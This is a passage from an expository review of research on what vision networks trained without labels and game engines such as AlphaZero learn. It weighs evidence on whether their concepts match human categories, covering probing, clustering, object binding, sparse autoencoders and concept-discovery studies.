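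| Purity of the group | Coherence, SeLa | Coherence, MoCo | Coherence with a similar wrong picture, SeLa | Coherence with a similar wrong picture, MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 89.8% | 55.3% | 56.8% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 60.0% | 63.2% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2% | 96.5% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 63.2% | 64.7% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 99.2% | 72.2% | 74.8% |

Each percentage comes from ten groups and 600 answers. Coherence was 99.0% for 20 of ImageNet's categories, so people recognised groups with a purity of only 0.4–0.5 nearly as well as these human-defined categories.

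One of SeLa's groups consists of babies. ImageNet has no category for babies, and the most common label in the group is "bassinet". This is a difficulty for the human-data explanation, because "baby" was neither a label nor a search term used to collect the photographs. The network presumably grouped the photographs because the babies look alike.

**Similar groups.** The last two columns of the table show results from a harder test, in which the wrong picture came from the group most similar to the right one. Accuracy fell to between 55% and 75%, even for groups with almost perfect purity. This is partly because the networks' photographs were split into three times as many groups as ImageNet has categories, so neighbouring groups often contain the same thing. For example, SeLa had separate groups for portraits and full-body views of snow leopards. The team didn't run this test on ImageNet's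 categories, so it is unclear how well people would do with groups made by humans. They might also struggle to tell similar categories apart, such as Norfolk and Norwich terriers.

The team then replaced the ten pictures with a short written description of the group. With descriptions written by people, workers answered correctly about 95% of the time for groups with a purity of 0.4–0.5, the same as for ImageNet categories described by their names (95.6%). They did almost as well with descriptions assembled by a captioning program, at 93.3% for SeLa and 90.7% for MoCo. For SeLa's least pure groups, workers were correct more often with a human description (84.2%) than with ten pictures (71.8%). The images in some of these groups had little in common except poor quality, which is easier to grasp from the words "low quality photo" than from the photos.

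**Agreement between the networks.** SeLa's and MoCo's groups agreed more with each other than with ImageNet's categories. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is a perfect match, the two networks scored 44.0 with each other, while SeLa scored 40.7 with ImageNet and MoCo 37.3. The result was similar when the team divided MoCo's representations into 1,000 groups, the same number as ImageNet has. But on a second measure of agreement, with the same 1,000 groups, SeLa's groups agreed slightly more with ImageNet's (8.3) than with MoCo's (6.8).

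The agreement could mean that both networks found groups that exist in the visible world. But the networks also had the same design and the same training photographs, either of which could make their groups alike.

The networks didn't rediscover all of ImageNet's categories either. They mostly grouped dogs by fur, colour, surroundings, activity and pose rather than breed, even though ImageNet contains many photographs of each breed. Someone who knows little about dogs might sort them the same way. Breeds are a clear example of categories that people can teach a network but that these two didn't form well by themselves.

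A coherent group doesn't have to match a kind of object. Laina and colleagues describe one group as "felt material" and another as "black circle". Workers could also have passed many tests by matching colours or backgrounds. The study didn't include an untrained network for comparison, and random weights might produce some groups that people can tell apart by colour alone. The group of babies is harder to explain this way, but the averages combine such groups with simpler ones.

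### Predicting the group from all the labels at once

Testing people is slow, so Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, developed a calculation that can compare many networks. A reverse probe uses all of a picture's labels to predict which group the picture belongs to, while an ordinary probe works in the opposite direction.

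The researchers used k-means to divide each network's representations of ImageNet photographs into 1,000 groups. They then gave every photograph many yes/no labels. One was its ImageNet category, and the others came from classifiers trained on human labels for objects, scenes, materials, textures and photographic style. Finally, they trained a linear model to predict each photograph's group from its labels and tested it on other photographs.

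The score is the mutual information between the group G and the full list of labels Y:

I(G; Y) = H(G) − H(G | Y)

Suppose there are four equally common groups, so H(G) is 2 bits. If half a bit of uncertainty about the group remains once the labels are known, the labels provide 1.5 bits of information about it. The researchers can't calculate the remaining uncertainty exactly, so they use the linear model's average error, which is at least as large. The score can therefore understate how much the labels reveal about the groups. The researchers then convert the score to a scale from 0 to 100.

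One consequence of the data-processing inequality is that even an untrained layer may contain all the information in a photograph. Forming groups first avoids this problem, because recording only which of 1,000 groups a picture belongs to discards most of that information. What remains depends on which similarities the network makes prominent.

Reverse probing can also find combinations of concepts. Suppose a network puts red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles into four separate groups, but arranges them so that a linear probe for "red" does no better than guessing. Linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT failed for the same reason. A reverse probe can still identify the right group by giving each group one point for every label that fits, so a red square scores 2 for its own group and at most 1 for any other. The network therefore has the concept "red square",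 even though a linear probe can't read "red" from it.

MoCo-v2, a later version of MoCo, similarly formed two groups of real photographs that both matched the ImageNet label "French horn". Labels for people and hands distinguished the groups, because one showed someone with the instrument. Each ImageNet photograph has only one label, which cannot express this distinction.

The researchers compared self-supervised networks with label-trained networks of the same design. The designs were ResNet-50, the image network described earlier, and ViT-Base, a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts a picture into small square patches and calculates a list of activations for each patch.

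| Network | Design | Labels used in training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | ResNet-50 | None | 55.9 |
| SeLa-v1 | ResNet-50 | None | 59.9 |
| DINO | ResNet-50 | None | 68.7 |
| MoCo-v3 | ResNet-50 | None | 71.5 |
| Label-trained classifier | ResNet-50 | ImageNet categories | 83.2 |
| MoCo-v3 | ViT-Base | None | 79.1 |
| DINO | ViT-Base | None | 81.5 |
| Label-trained classifier | ViT-Base | ImageNet categories | 94.4 |

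Training with labels clearly brings a network's groups closer to human categories. Part of the measured gap comes from the test itself, however, because the reverse probe's labels include the ImageNet categories that the classifiers were trained to predict. The best self-supervised transformer scored 81.5, close to the label-trained ResNet-50, so a change of design made up most of a difference that might have seemed due to labels.

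As self-supervised methods improved, their groups also moved closer to ImageNet's categories. With those categories as the only labels, MoCo-v1 scored 47.7 and MoCo-v3 scored 67.7. Adding labels for texture and colour raised MoCo-v1's score by about a point but didn't improve MoCo-v3's. MoCo-v3 seems to group photographs more by the kind of object and less by surface appearance than MoCo-v1 does.

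The task explanation predicts this, if ImageNet's categories mostly reflect real visible differences. But people found the photographs by searching for those categories, so the pictures themselves may fall into matching clusters. Labels also influence which self-supervised methods researchers adopt, because these methods are routinely judged by how well a linear probe can recover ImageNet categories from the features they produce. A method that organised pictures in an equally useful but less human way would score badly and might never become popular.

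### Which parts of a picture belong together

A network can sort whole photographs without representing the separate objects in them. The best-known sign that networks trained without labels do represent separate objects came from DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues introduced in 2021. DINO trains two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. Both receive altered crops of the same photograph, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the targets don't come from people.

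When DINO is used to train a vision transformer, the network's attention weights trace the outlines of objects, although it was never given any outlines. DINO's successors, DINOv2 and DINOv3, are larger and more capable, but their object outlines are not necessarily better. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) treats the original DINO's results as the target for both. Pareidolia is the tendency to see objects where there are none, and the paper finds it only faintly in the original DINO.

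In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested for objects more directly. Their probe used the activations of two image patches to predict whether both belonged to the same object. The correct answers came from ADE20K, a collection of pictures in which people have outlined the objects.

A linear probe is poorly suited to this concept. Suppose one activation is +1 for patches of one dog and −1 for patches of another. Adding the two patches' activations gives 2 or −2 when they belong to the same dog and 0 when they don't, and no single threshold separates these cases. Multiplying them gives +1 for the same dog and −1 for different dogs. The team therefore used a quadratic probe, which multiplies the patches' activations:

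probability = σ(xᵀWy + b)

Here x and y are the two patches' activations, W is a matrix of learned weights and σ is the sigmoid function. In most pairs, the two patches belong to different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The last column shows each network's improvement over 72.6% as a share of the largest possible improvement, 27.4 percentage points.

| Network | Training | Best accuracy | Share of possible improvement |
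|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Matching altered crops, no labels | 90.2% | 64% |
| DINOv2-Giant | Matching altered crops, no labels | 88.8% | 59% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L) | ImageNet categories | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP (ViT-L) | Captions | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE (ViT-L) | Filling in hidden patches, no labels | 76.3% | 14% |

DINOv2 did better than the network trained on human categories, so labels aren't necessary for this concept. The networks were trained on different pictures, though, so this result doesn't show that lacking labels helped. MAE also trained without labels and did worst. For this concept, the training task seems to matter more than whether people labelled the pictures.

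The way the network groups patches also changes with depth. In a test picture with three red cars and a red boat, DINOv2's early layers linked patches with similar surfaces. Its middle layers linked patches of the same car, and later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together. A probe of the last layer alone would miss much of the information about separate objects.

Li and colleagues tested whether DINOv2 uses this information by shuffling the part of the activations that the probe relies on among the patches of each picture. A newly trained model then outlined separate objects less accurately (its average overlap score fell from 35.1% to 28.2%), and DINOv2's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Replacing that part with its average over the true object instead raised the overlap score from 35.1% to 37.0%. The researchers don't claim to have shown a causal link, and shuffled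 activations may be unlike any that the network normally produces.

**Is it really a concept of an object?** A person knows that a dog's nose and tail belong to the same dog however far apart they are. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, tested whether the probe's answers have this property in DINOv2 and DINOv3. For two patches of the same object, the probability of the answer "same" fell with the distance d between them:

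P(same) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

The first term is the effect of nearness, and c is a floor that doesn't depend on distance. In one test of DINOv3, λ was about 5.5 patches, so the nearness effect shrank to 37% of its size over that distance. The probability fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart. Large objects are affected most. For patches of the same object, accuracy fell from 97.5% when the object covered two to four patches to 61.6% when it covered 64 or more.

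The floor seems to reflect the kind of object. The probe was worse at separating two objects of the same kind, such as two chairs, than two objects of different kinds, by 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. A simple measure of similarity between the patches' activations showed less than half of this effect, so the probe had detected more than a general resemblance.

The high overall accuracy therefore comes partly from easy cases, because two random patches of the same object are usually close together. DINOv2 and DINOv3 represent something that often agrees with the human concept of an object, but it appears to combine whether patches are near each other with whether they belong to the same kind of thing. Singal found the same pattern in CLIP, which learned from captions, so this difference from the human concept isn't limited to networks trained without labels.

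### Single concepts inside DINOv2

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in DINOv2 without first choosing a list. They trained a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 32,000 features on the network's activations for 1.4 million ImageNet pictures. Eight features per patch were enough to explain more than 88% of the variation in the activations. To make the dictionary more reproducible, they required each feature's direction to be a mixture of real activations.

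They then trained linear models to use DINOv2 for three tasks, and calculated which features contributed most to each:

- For outlining objects, all of the top 50 features were active along edges and contours.
- For estimating depth, the main features fell into three families, which responded to converging lines, to shadows and to changes in texture.
- For recognising categories, the important features included objects and their parts, but also features that were active everywhere except on the object.

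The depth result is good evidence for the task explanation. People use the same three cues to judge distance in a flat picture, and DINOv2 received no information about depth in training. The researchers also tested their interpretation of the features by removing particular cues from the pictures, for example by blurring the shadows, and the three families responded differently.

Human choices still influenced the findings. The researchers used three tasks and their correct answers to select which of the 32,000 features to examine, and they chose the descriptions. The third kind of feature is easy to describe wrongly. One of these features is active across the background of rabbit pictures, but only when the rabbit is present. Its meaning is therefore closer to "there is a rabbit, but not here" than to a concept such as "grass", which a heat map would suggest.

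The analysis has no label-trained network for comparison. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, using three kinds of sparse autoencoder and three collections of photographs. They adapted the automated interpretability score to pictures by giving a language model captions for 16 squares of each picture. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

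By this measure, DINOv2's features were easier to interpret than those of a label-trained vision transformer in eight of the nine comparisons. With the most efficient type of autoencoder, for example, DINOv2 scored 0.43 on ImageNet photographs and the label-trained network scored 0.42. But the label-trained network had higher monosemanticity scores in all nine comparisons, often by a wide margin. This score is high when the pictures that activate a feature resemble one another.

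Which network seems to have more recognisable features thus depends on the score used. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough. They checked the automated score against human judgement only in a small survey of two features, where its correlation with people's results was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The ten-example test is slower, but its result is easier to interpret because people either recognise the group or they don't.

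### How much human choice remains

All of these networks trained on pictures that people took, and most of the pictures had also been selected in some way. SeLa and MoCo used ImageNet, whose pictures were found by searching for category names and tend to show a single object near the centre. DINOv2's developers chose its unlabelled web images partly for their similarity to existing curated collections, including ImageNet. ImageNet therefore influenced DINOv2's training data, even though the network trained without labels.

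One way to look for this influence is to test the networks on different photographs. In the reverse-probing study, Laina and colleagues applied four networks trained on ImageNet to photographs from Places-365, a collection of scenes. Human labels still predicted the networks' 1,000 groups fairly well, with scores between 54.8 and 58.3. The groups therefore make some sense to people even when the pictures don't show one central object. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for ImageNet, because the researchers used different labels.

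The reverse probes did much worse in a second test on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects taken from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. The researchers kept the groups and probes from ImageNet and used them on these photographs. The share of pictures for which the probe predicted the right group fell from 40.3% to 12.7% for MoCo-v2 and from 47.6% to 20.6% for SeLa-v2.

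This could mean that the networks' groups depend on how people usually photograph things. A network might not group a chair lying on its side with other chairs. But the labels came from classifiers that had also learned from ordinary photographs, and they may have failed to recognise the chair. The test can't separate the network's errors from errors in the labels.

The cleanest comparison would use two networks that differ only in whether people selected their training pictures. Purushwalkam and Gupta came close to testing the effect of framing by comparing a network trained on whole scenes with one trained on crops of single objects. The scene-trained network did only slightly worse on pictures of single objects, so recognition doesn't require careful framing. But the scenes and crops came from the same human collection, so the experiment didn't test what happens when nobody selects the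 subjects.

The training methods contain assumptions of their own. SeLa, MoCo and DINO all learn to match altered crops of the same photograph. Because ImageNet photographs usually centre on one object, this comes close to labelling which parts belong to the same object. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why DINOv2 represents objects so well.

MAE's poor result fits this suggestion. MAE learns by filling in hidden patches, which doesn't require it to treat two crops as the same thing. If objects were simply the best way to describe any picture, one might expect MAE to represent them too. It may do so in a form that the quadratic probe can't read, and its training pictures differed from DINOv2's. Still, the comparison is a reason not to attribute DINOv2's objects to the visible world alone. Even without labels, DINOv2's training included its designers' assumption that a picture's subject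 stays the same when the crop changes.

A camera on a young child's head records whatever is in front of the child, including half-hidden toys and blurred floors, so no photographer frames the images and no search engine selects them. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reviews several studies that trained networks on such recordings.

In one of them, from 2020, the network learned by predicting which part of the recording a frame came from, a task called temporal classification. The target is a time, so it contains no category names, but the network still formed representations of high-level visual categories. A 2023 study found that the order of an infant's experiences also provides a useful signal for learning. These results are better evidence for the task explanation than anything from ImageNet, because nobody chose the frames to illustrate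 a category.

Training on video is harder than training on selected photographs, especially if the network receives the video once and in order, as a child would. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, and the scenes change over the months, so new material can overwrite what the network learned earlier. Researchers have reduced this forgetting by storing old frames and mixing them with new ones. Training without labels may also help, since a 2022 study found less forgetting in self-supervised representations than in label-trained ones.

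These networks also learn only from the camera's video, so they have no names for their categories. Other researchers have added the speech that accompanies the video, and these networks can learn the meanings of words. But a parent who says "ball" while the child is looking at one supplies something close to a label, so networks trained with speech aren't evidence about learning without human categories.

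Bowers (2025) objects that such networks learn too differently from children to support conclusions about human cognition. The objection matters less for where networks' concepts come from, because a network can show which categories can be learned from unselected video even if it learns nothing like a child does.

A more relevant limit is that the child's home is full of cups, chairs and toys that people designed to be easy to tell apart and use. A network that learns to separate cups from chairs in such video has found a real difference in its input, but people created that difference when they designed the objects.

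## What do networks learn that no human label names?

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for 209 human concepts. Even perfect probe scores could not have shown whether these concepts make up most of what the network computes or only a small part. The researchers acknowledge that using a fixed list biases their picture of the network towards the concepts on that list.

How much of a self-taught network people can't name matters for the task explanation. If people could name nearly everything in the network, chess would seem to lead any strong player to roughly the human set of concepts. If they could name only a little, chess might favour a much larger set of patterns, and the human concepts would be only the ones people looked for.

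The list of human concepts tested in AlphaZero seems incomplete, because most of their probe scores stop rising about halfway through the network. In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues conclude that these concepts cover only the earlier layers, and that the later blocks either choose moves or compute features not on the list.

### Searching without a list

Researchers who first define a concept, such as "White can capture the queen", can test whether the network represents it and may find that it doesn't. If they instead start with a pattern in the activations and then look for a description, they will rarely fail to find one, because some description fits almost any handful of examples. A search that doesn't start from a list of concepts therefore needs other checks.

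The pattern should turn up again when researchers repeat the search with other inputs or a newly trained network. Changing it should change the network's output. After studying some examples, people should also be able to recognise or use the pattern in new cases, even if they have no word for it. Online workers passed a test like this last one for many groups of photographs that ImageNet's categories don't name. A good score from a sparse autoencoder is not enough, since partly random autoencoders score nearly as well.

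### Factors in AlphaZero's activations

McGrath and colleagues made a first attempt with non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that breaks activations down into parts that can only be added together. Each of AlphaZero's blocks produces 256 activations for each of the 64 squares. The method approximates the list z for a square as a mixture of 36 shared lists, called factors:

z ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + ω₃₆f₃₆, with no negative numbers in the weights ω or the factors f

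With two factors, f₁ = (2, 0, 1) and f₂ = (0, 3, 1), a square with weights 1 and 2 would have the activations (2, 6, 3). The factors are the same for every square and position, and only the weights change. The team fitted them to 10,000 positions by minimising the squared error, without concept labels. They then drew each factor's 64 weights as a heat map on the chessboard. With 36 factors in each of 20 blocks, they had 720 factors to interpret.

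The researchers recognised some of the factors. One showed where the player's pieces could move diagonally, and another did the same for the opponent's. In the first block, the factor covered only moves of up to three squares towards one corner, which is consistent with the network needing several blocks to work out long moves. A factor in the third block counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would help the network work out exchanges. Another seemed to mark good moves for the player, such as taking an undefended queen.

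Most factors in the later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. They may have used the wrong number of factors. The activations for a square may no longer describe what is happening around that square, which would make a heat map misleading. A factor may also be too complex to understand without first tracing the earlier factors it depends on.

The researchers introduced human language when they looked at the maps and described them. They showed each factor on 50 randomly chosen positions, and their descriptions fitted most of these. They say an interpretation is definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input. They did not report such a test for these factors, so even the factors they recognised have not passed the checks for stability and effect on play.

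A second analysis shows how easily correlations can lead to a wrong description of an activation. The team used 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games to calculate which pieces on which squares tended to accompany each activation. One activation in the first block could respond only to pieces near the square e4, yet it also correlated with rooks in the corners. The pattern near e4 occurs mostly in openings, when the rooks have not yet moved. Someone who saw only the correlations might have named a concept that combined the centre with the corners.

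### Concepts from AlphaZero's choice between plans

Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack. They call the machine's knowledge M and human knowledge H. The team wanted the difference, M − H, which probes for human concepts miss because they can find only the overlap, M ∩ H. They cite as an example move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which surprised Lee and the commentators.

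The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant. This is stricter than defining a concept as a function that assigns a value to each input. The team represents a concept as a direction v in the activations of one layer.

**Finding a direction.** AlphaZero's search explores many lines of play and prefers some to others. The team assumed that one or more concepts motivate the preferred plan, so that a concept should be more strongly present along the preferred line than along a rejected one. They looked for the v with the smallest L1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of its numbers:

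minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the layer's activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines, respectively. In practice the inequality needs some margin, because otherwise a list of zeros would satisfy it with the smallest possible norm.

Suppose a layer has three activations, the required margin is 1, and the preferred line's activations exceed the rejected line's by (2, 1, 0) after one move and by (2, −1, 3) after two. The solution with the smallest L1 norm is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which separates the lines by exactly 1 both times. The direction v = (0, 1, 0.67) also meets the margin, but its norm is 1.67 instead of 0.5. Minimising the L1 norm therefore tends to keep only the few activations needed to separate the lines.

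The team added more constraints by comparing the preferred line with rejected lines that branched off later. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, and ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally good. They also checked the method on known concepts, where it found good directions from little data.

A layer with 16,384 activations has so many possible directions that one will nearly always separate a few lines of play, so finding one is weak evidence of a concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their directions represented known concepts or applied to only one position. The case for new concepts therefore depends on the steps they took after finding the directions.

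To choose which layers to search, the team ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmaster games through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions that each set of activations covered (its rank). In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In the layer that produces the move probabilities, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw inputs had almost the same rank, 728 and 730, so the researchers concluded that more varied positions did not explain the difference.

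That conclusion is too strong. The rank of the input measures the variety of single entries, such as a rook on d1, but not of their combinations. AlphaZero's games could contain unusual combinations of ordinary piece placements, which would raise the rank in later layers without raising it in the input. The result shows that AlphaZero's games produce some activations that human games don't, but these need not correspond to concepts.

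**Teaching another network.** For each direction, the team collected other positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line satisfied the same constraints. They then chose an earlier copy of AlphaZero to teach, taking the latest one that chose the same move as the finished network in less than 20% of the positions. They trained this copy on some of the positions to match the finished network's move probabilities and kept the rest for testing. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

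As a control, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, with AlphaZero's moves as the answers, and improved much less. In the examples shown, a student from training step 16,000 made 50 passes through a small set of concept positions and reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play.

However, the students trained on concept positions also improved more on random positions than the control students did. The concept positions may have been better for teaching chess in general, so part of the improvement may have come from general skill rather than the particular concept.

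**Comparing with human games.** The team kept only concepts that AlphaZero's games could describe better than human games. For each source of games, they calculated a set of basic directions and measured how well k of them could be combined to rebuild v:

novelty = (error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games)

A concept passed if this was positive for every value of k that they tried. This filter eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both.

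The novelty test is lenient, because a concept passes even if human games describe it only slightly worse than AlphaZero's games do. The directions also came from AlphaZero's own lines of play, which may give its games an advantage. And because the test compares only games, a concept could pass if grandmasters understand it but it rarely comes up in human play. The team also chose positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. This makes it likely that the concepts are advanced, but not that they are new to people.

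### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, could learn the surviving concepts. Each first solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

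| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

All four improved. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept (standard error 0.12), which the team calls statistically significant.

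That standard error looks too small. The eight rises and two falls add up to 11 extra puzzles, which implies a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors, not 7. The result is weaker still if only the direction of each change is counted. If each of the ten changes were equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least eight would be rises about 5% of the time. The puzzles for one grandmaster also aren't fully independent of one another. Schut and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept and say that a larger one is needed for statistical conclusions.

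A bigger problem is that no control group of grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions before taking the same final test. The participants may have learned only that the answer was often a quiet or strange-looking move, and then searched harder for such moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think grandmasters are less susceptible because they routinely look for unobvious ideas. The final puzzles may also have been easier, although the team assigned puzzles to the two tests at random.

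A better design would teach each grandmaster one concept, then test them on that concept and on one they weren't taught. If scores rose equally on both, the grandmasters would have learned AlphaZero's style or how to solve puzzles in general. If scores rose mainly on the taught concept, they would have learned something specific from practising on similar positions. That would be good evidence of a concept, because choosing the right move in new positions of one kind is much of what it means to have a chess concept. It would not show whether the concept was new.

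Two puzzles for the same concept show how hard it is to tell. In one, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. In the other puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king.

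Provoking a weakness and sacrificing material for a lasting advantage are both familiar ideas, but the researchers think the combination is new. The grandmaster called the second idea useful but "not natural". The researchers admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

The researchers used human language to describe the results, but not to find the directions or teach the grandmasters. They also drew a graph linking AlphaZero's concepts to human-labelled ones, which connected this concept to "space" and to recapturing pieces. Such links may help to explain a new concept, but they describe it in terms of existing ones.

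The study seriously attempted only one of the three checks, learnability. The team did not change AlphaZero's activations along the directions to see whether its moves changed, or look for the same concepts in a second trained network. Lomasov and colleagues add that the analysis covered only standard chess. A general idea about the game should also work in Chess960, where the pieces start in other arrangements.

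### Chess and Go motifs written by language models

More recent methods produce descriptions that people can read immediately, but they bring in human language much earlier. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked language models to propose motifs, patterns that are either present or absent on a board. The models wrote each motif as a short computer program with a name and a one-sentence description.

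Their method, BinProp, tested every proposal on 100,000 positions that were good for the player to move and 100,000 that were bad. The usefulness of a motif f was

Δ(f) = share of good positions with the motif − share of bad positions with it

For example, being ahead in material occurred in 61.5% of the good positions and 5.5% of the bad ones, so its Δ was 56 percentage points. The method kept motifs with a Δ above 1 percentage point, unless they overlapped too much with a better one. The model made 100 attempts and received the result after each one. Eight language models produced 192 motifs in total.

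Many of the rules were familiar, such as having two bishops. Others were unlike anything in an ordinary chess book. One counted material only in a block of 16 central squares. Another applied when the share of legal moves that risked losing the moving piece was at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent. Anyone can understand these rules, but players wouldn't necessarily find them useful as concepts.

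Press and Golubev also tested how well motifs explained why Stockfish preferred one move to another. A good motif had to be present on eight new boards that followed the better move, absent on eight that followed a worse one, and absent on eight where the player had started well but then lost the advantage. The score was the lowest of the accuracies on these three sets of boards. The best language model averaged 0.296 over 100 starting positions with BinProp and 0.031 when simply asked for explanations.

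This is a large improvement, but the final score is still low. Tossing a coin for each board would average about 0.35. Real motifs can do worse because boards from the same game resemble one another, so a motif that is wrong about one is often wrong about all of them. Fifteen titled chess players preferred BinProp's explanations in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no preference.

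The same method worked for Go, where it raised the best model's score from 0.159 to 0.314. The motifs in Go included estimates of territory from nearby stones and comparisons of how many stones each side had in danger of capture.

BinProp does not use an engine's activations, and Press and Golubev say that their score does not measure whether a motif matches the engine's reasoning. The motifs describe what good positions have in common, not what a network has learned. The language models had also trained on human text, so they may have started from human ideas about chess and Go. Stockfish's evaluations and the tests on new boards show which proposals are useful, but the method can't find a pattern that no language model proposes.

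### Visual concepts from unlabelled photographs

Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, used a similar approach for pictures. A model that handles both images and text wrote several descriptions of each photograph. A separate CLIP network then scored how well each description picked out its own photograph from a batch of 1,300:

score = log [exp(t · v / τ) / Σ exp(t · v′ / τ)]

Here t is CLIP's representation of the description, v is its representation of the right photograph, and the sum runs over all the photographs v′ in the batch. The constant τ controls how much small differences count. A description that fits every photograph equally well, such as "a picture", scores log(1/1,300), or about −7.2, while a perfect one scores 0. The team then trained the describing model to prefer its higher-scoring descriptions, and repeated the process for 10 rounds.

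This training used photographs from a collection of plants and animals, but no category names, labels or human judgements. The team then turned the descriptions into a list of concepts and scored each picture on how closely CLIP matched it to each concept. A simple classifier, which did train on labels, used these scores to predict categories in eight collections, including birds, galaxies and medical scans. Its average accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 62.9% when the concepts came from the same describing model before the extra training.

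The method also found coloured calibration patches, which were not the intended subject of the pictures, in a collection of skin photographs. The patches often appeared beside harmless growths, and a classifier had learned to treat them as a sign that a growth was harmless. Xiang and colleagues used their concepts to find the affected training pictures and removed them. The error rate that the patches caused on malignant growths then fell from 74.9% to 59.9%, which shows that the concept mattered to the classifier.

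Xiang and colleagues call the method self-supervised, but the term applies only to the extra training. The describing model had already learned from human language, and CLIP had learned from captions. The method could find only concepts that the describing model could put into words and CLIP could match to a picture. The study therefore shows that researchers can find useful concepts without labelling a new collection, but not what a vision network would learn without human language. A visual pattern with no good description in English would get a low score, however useful it was.

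### Alien to people, or not yet described?

Nobody knows how much of AlphaZero's calculation lies outside the human concepts that researchers have tested. One view is that people could not learn to think with this part. The other is that people could understand it but have not yet worked out how to describe it.

Lomasov and colleagues interpreted a chess transformer's concepts as alien because probe scores fell, but falling scores don't show that unknown concepts had replaced the six known ones. AlphaZero's unexplained factors are somewhat better evidence, since they describe actual activity in the network, and many are in the later blocks where human concepts stop becoming easier to read. The grandmasters' reactions also partly fit the alien interpretation. Even after seeing AlphaZero's solution, one called an idea hard to spot.

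If the grandmasters' improvement was real, however, human experts can learn at least some of what AlphaZero has learned beyond human play. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from human players mostly in how it combines familiar concepts and when it treats them as relevant. For example, it gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. Closer study has also made other features easier to understand. In the Leela network, researchers traced a feature for squares that an enemy rook defends along its row, which has no common name but can be described in one sentence.

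The unexplained factors may not be real units of the network's calculation. Matrix factorisation always returns the number of factors the researcher requests, so it would return 36 even if the network used a different number. If the method split one understandable feature into several factors, or merged several features into one, the results would look strange to people even though the features themselves would not.

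The dispute is also hard to settle by describing more features. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts, because its words already have meanings. A successful description can therefore make a new concept look like an old one. A rule with 300 conditions, on the other hand, could be perfectly accurate and still be useless to a player during a game. It is better to test whether people can learn to use a pattern than whether someone can write it down.

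So far, however, researchers have mostly looked for patterns that would pass such a test. Schut and colleagues kept only directions that they could teach to another network, Press and Golubev kept rules that a language model could write, and Xiang and colleagues kept descriptions that CLIP could match. Any of these steps might have removed a concept that people could never learn, along with the noise. The 97.6% of directions that failed the teaching step don't settle whether such concepts exist, because the candidates also included known concepts and patterns that applied to a single position.
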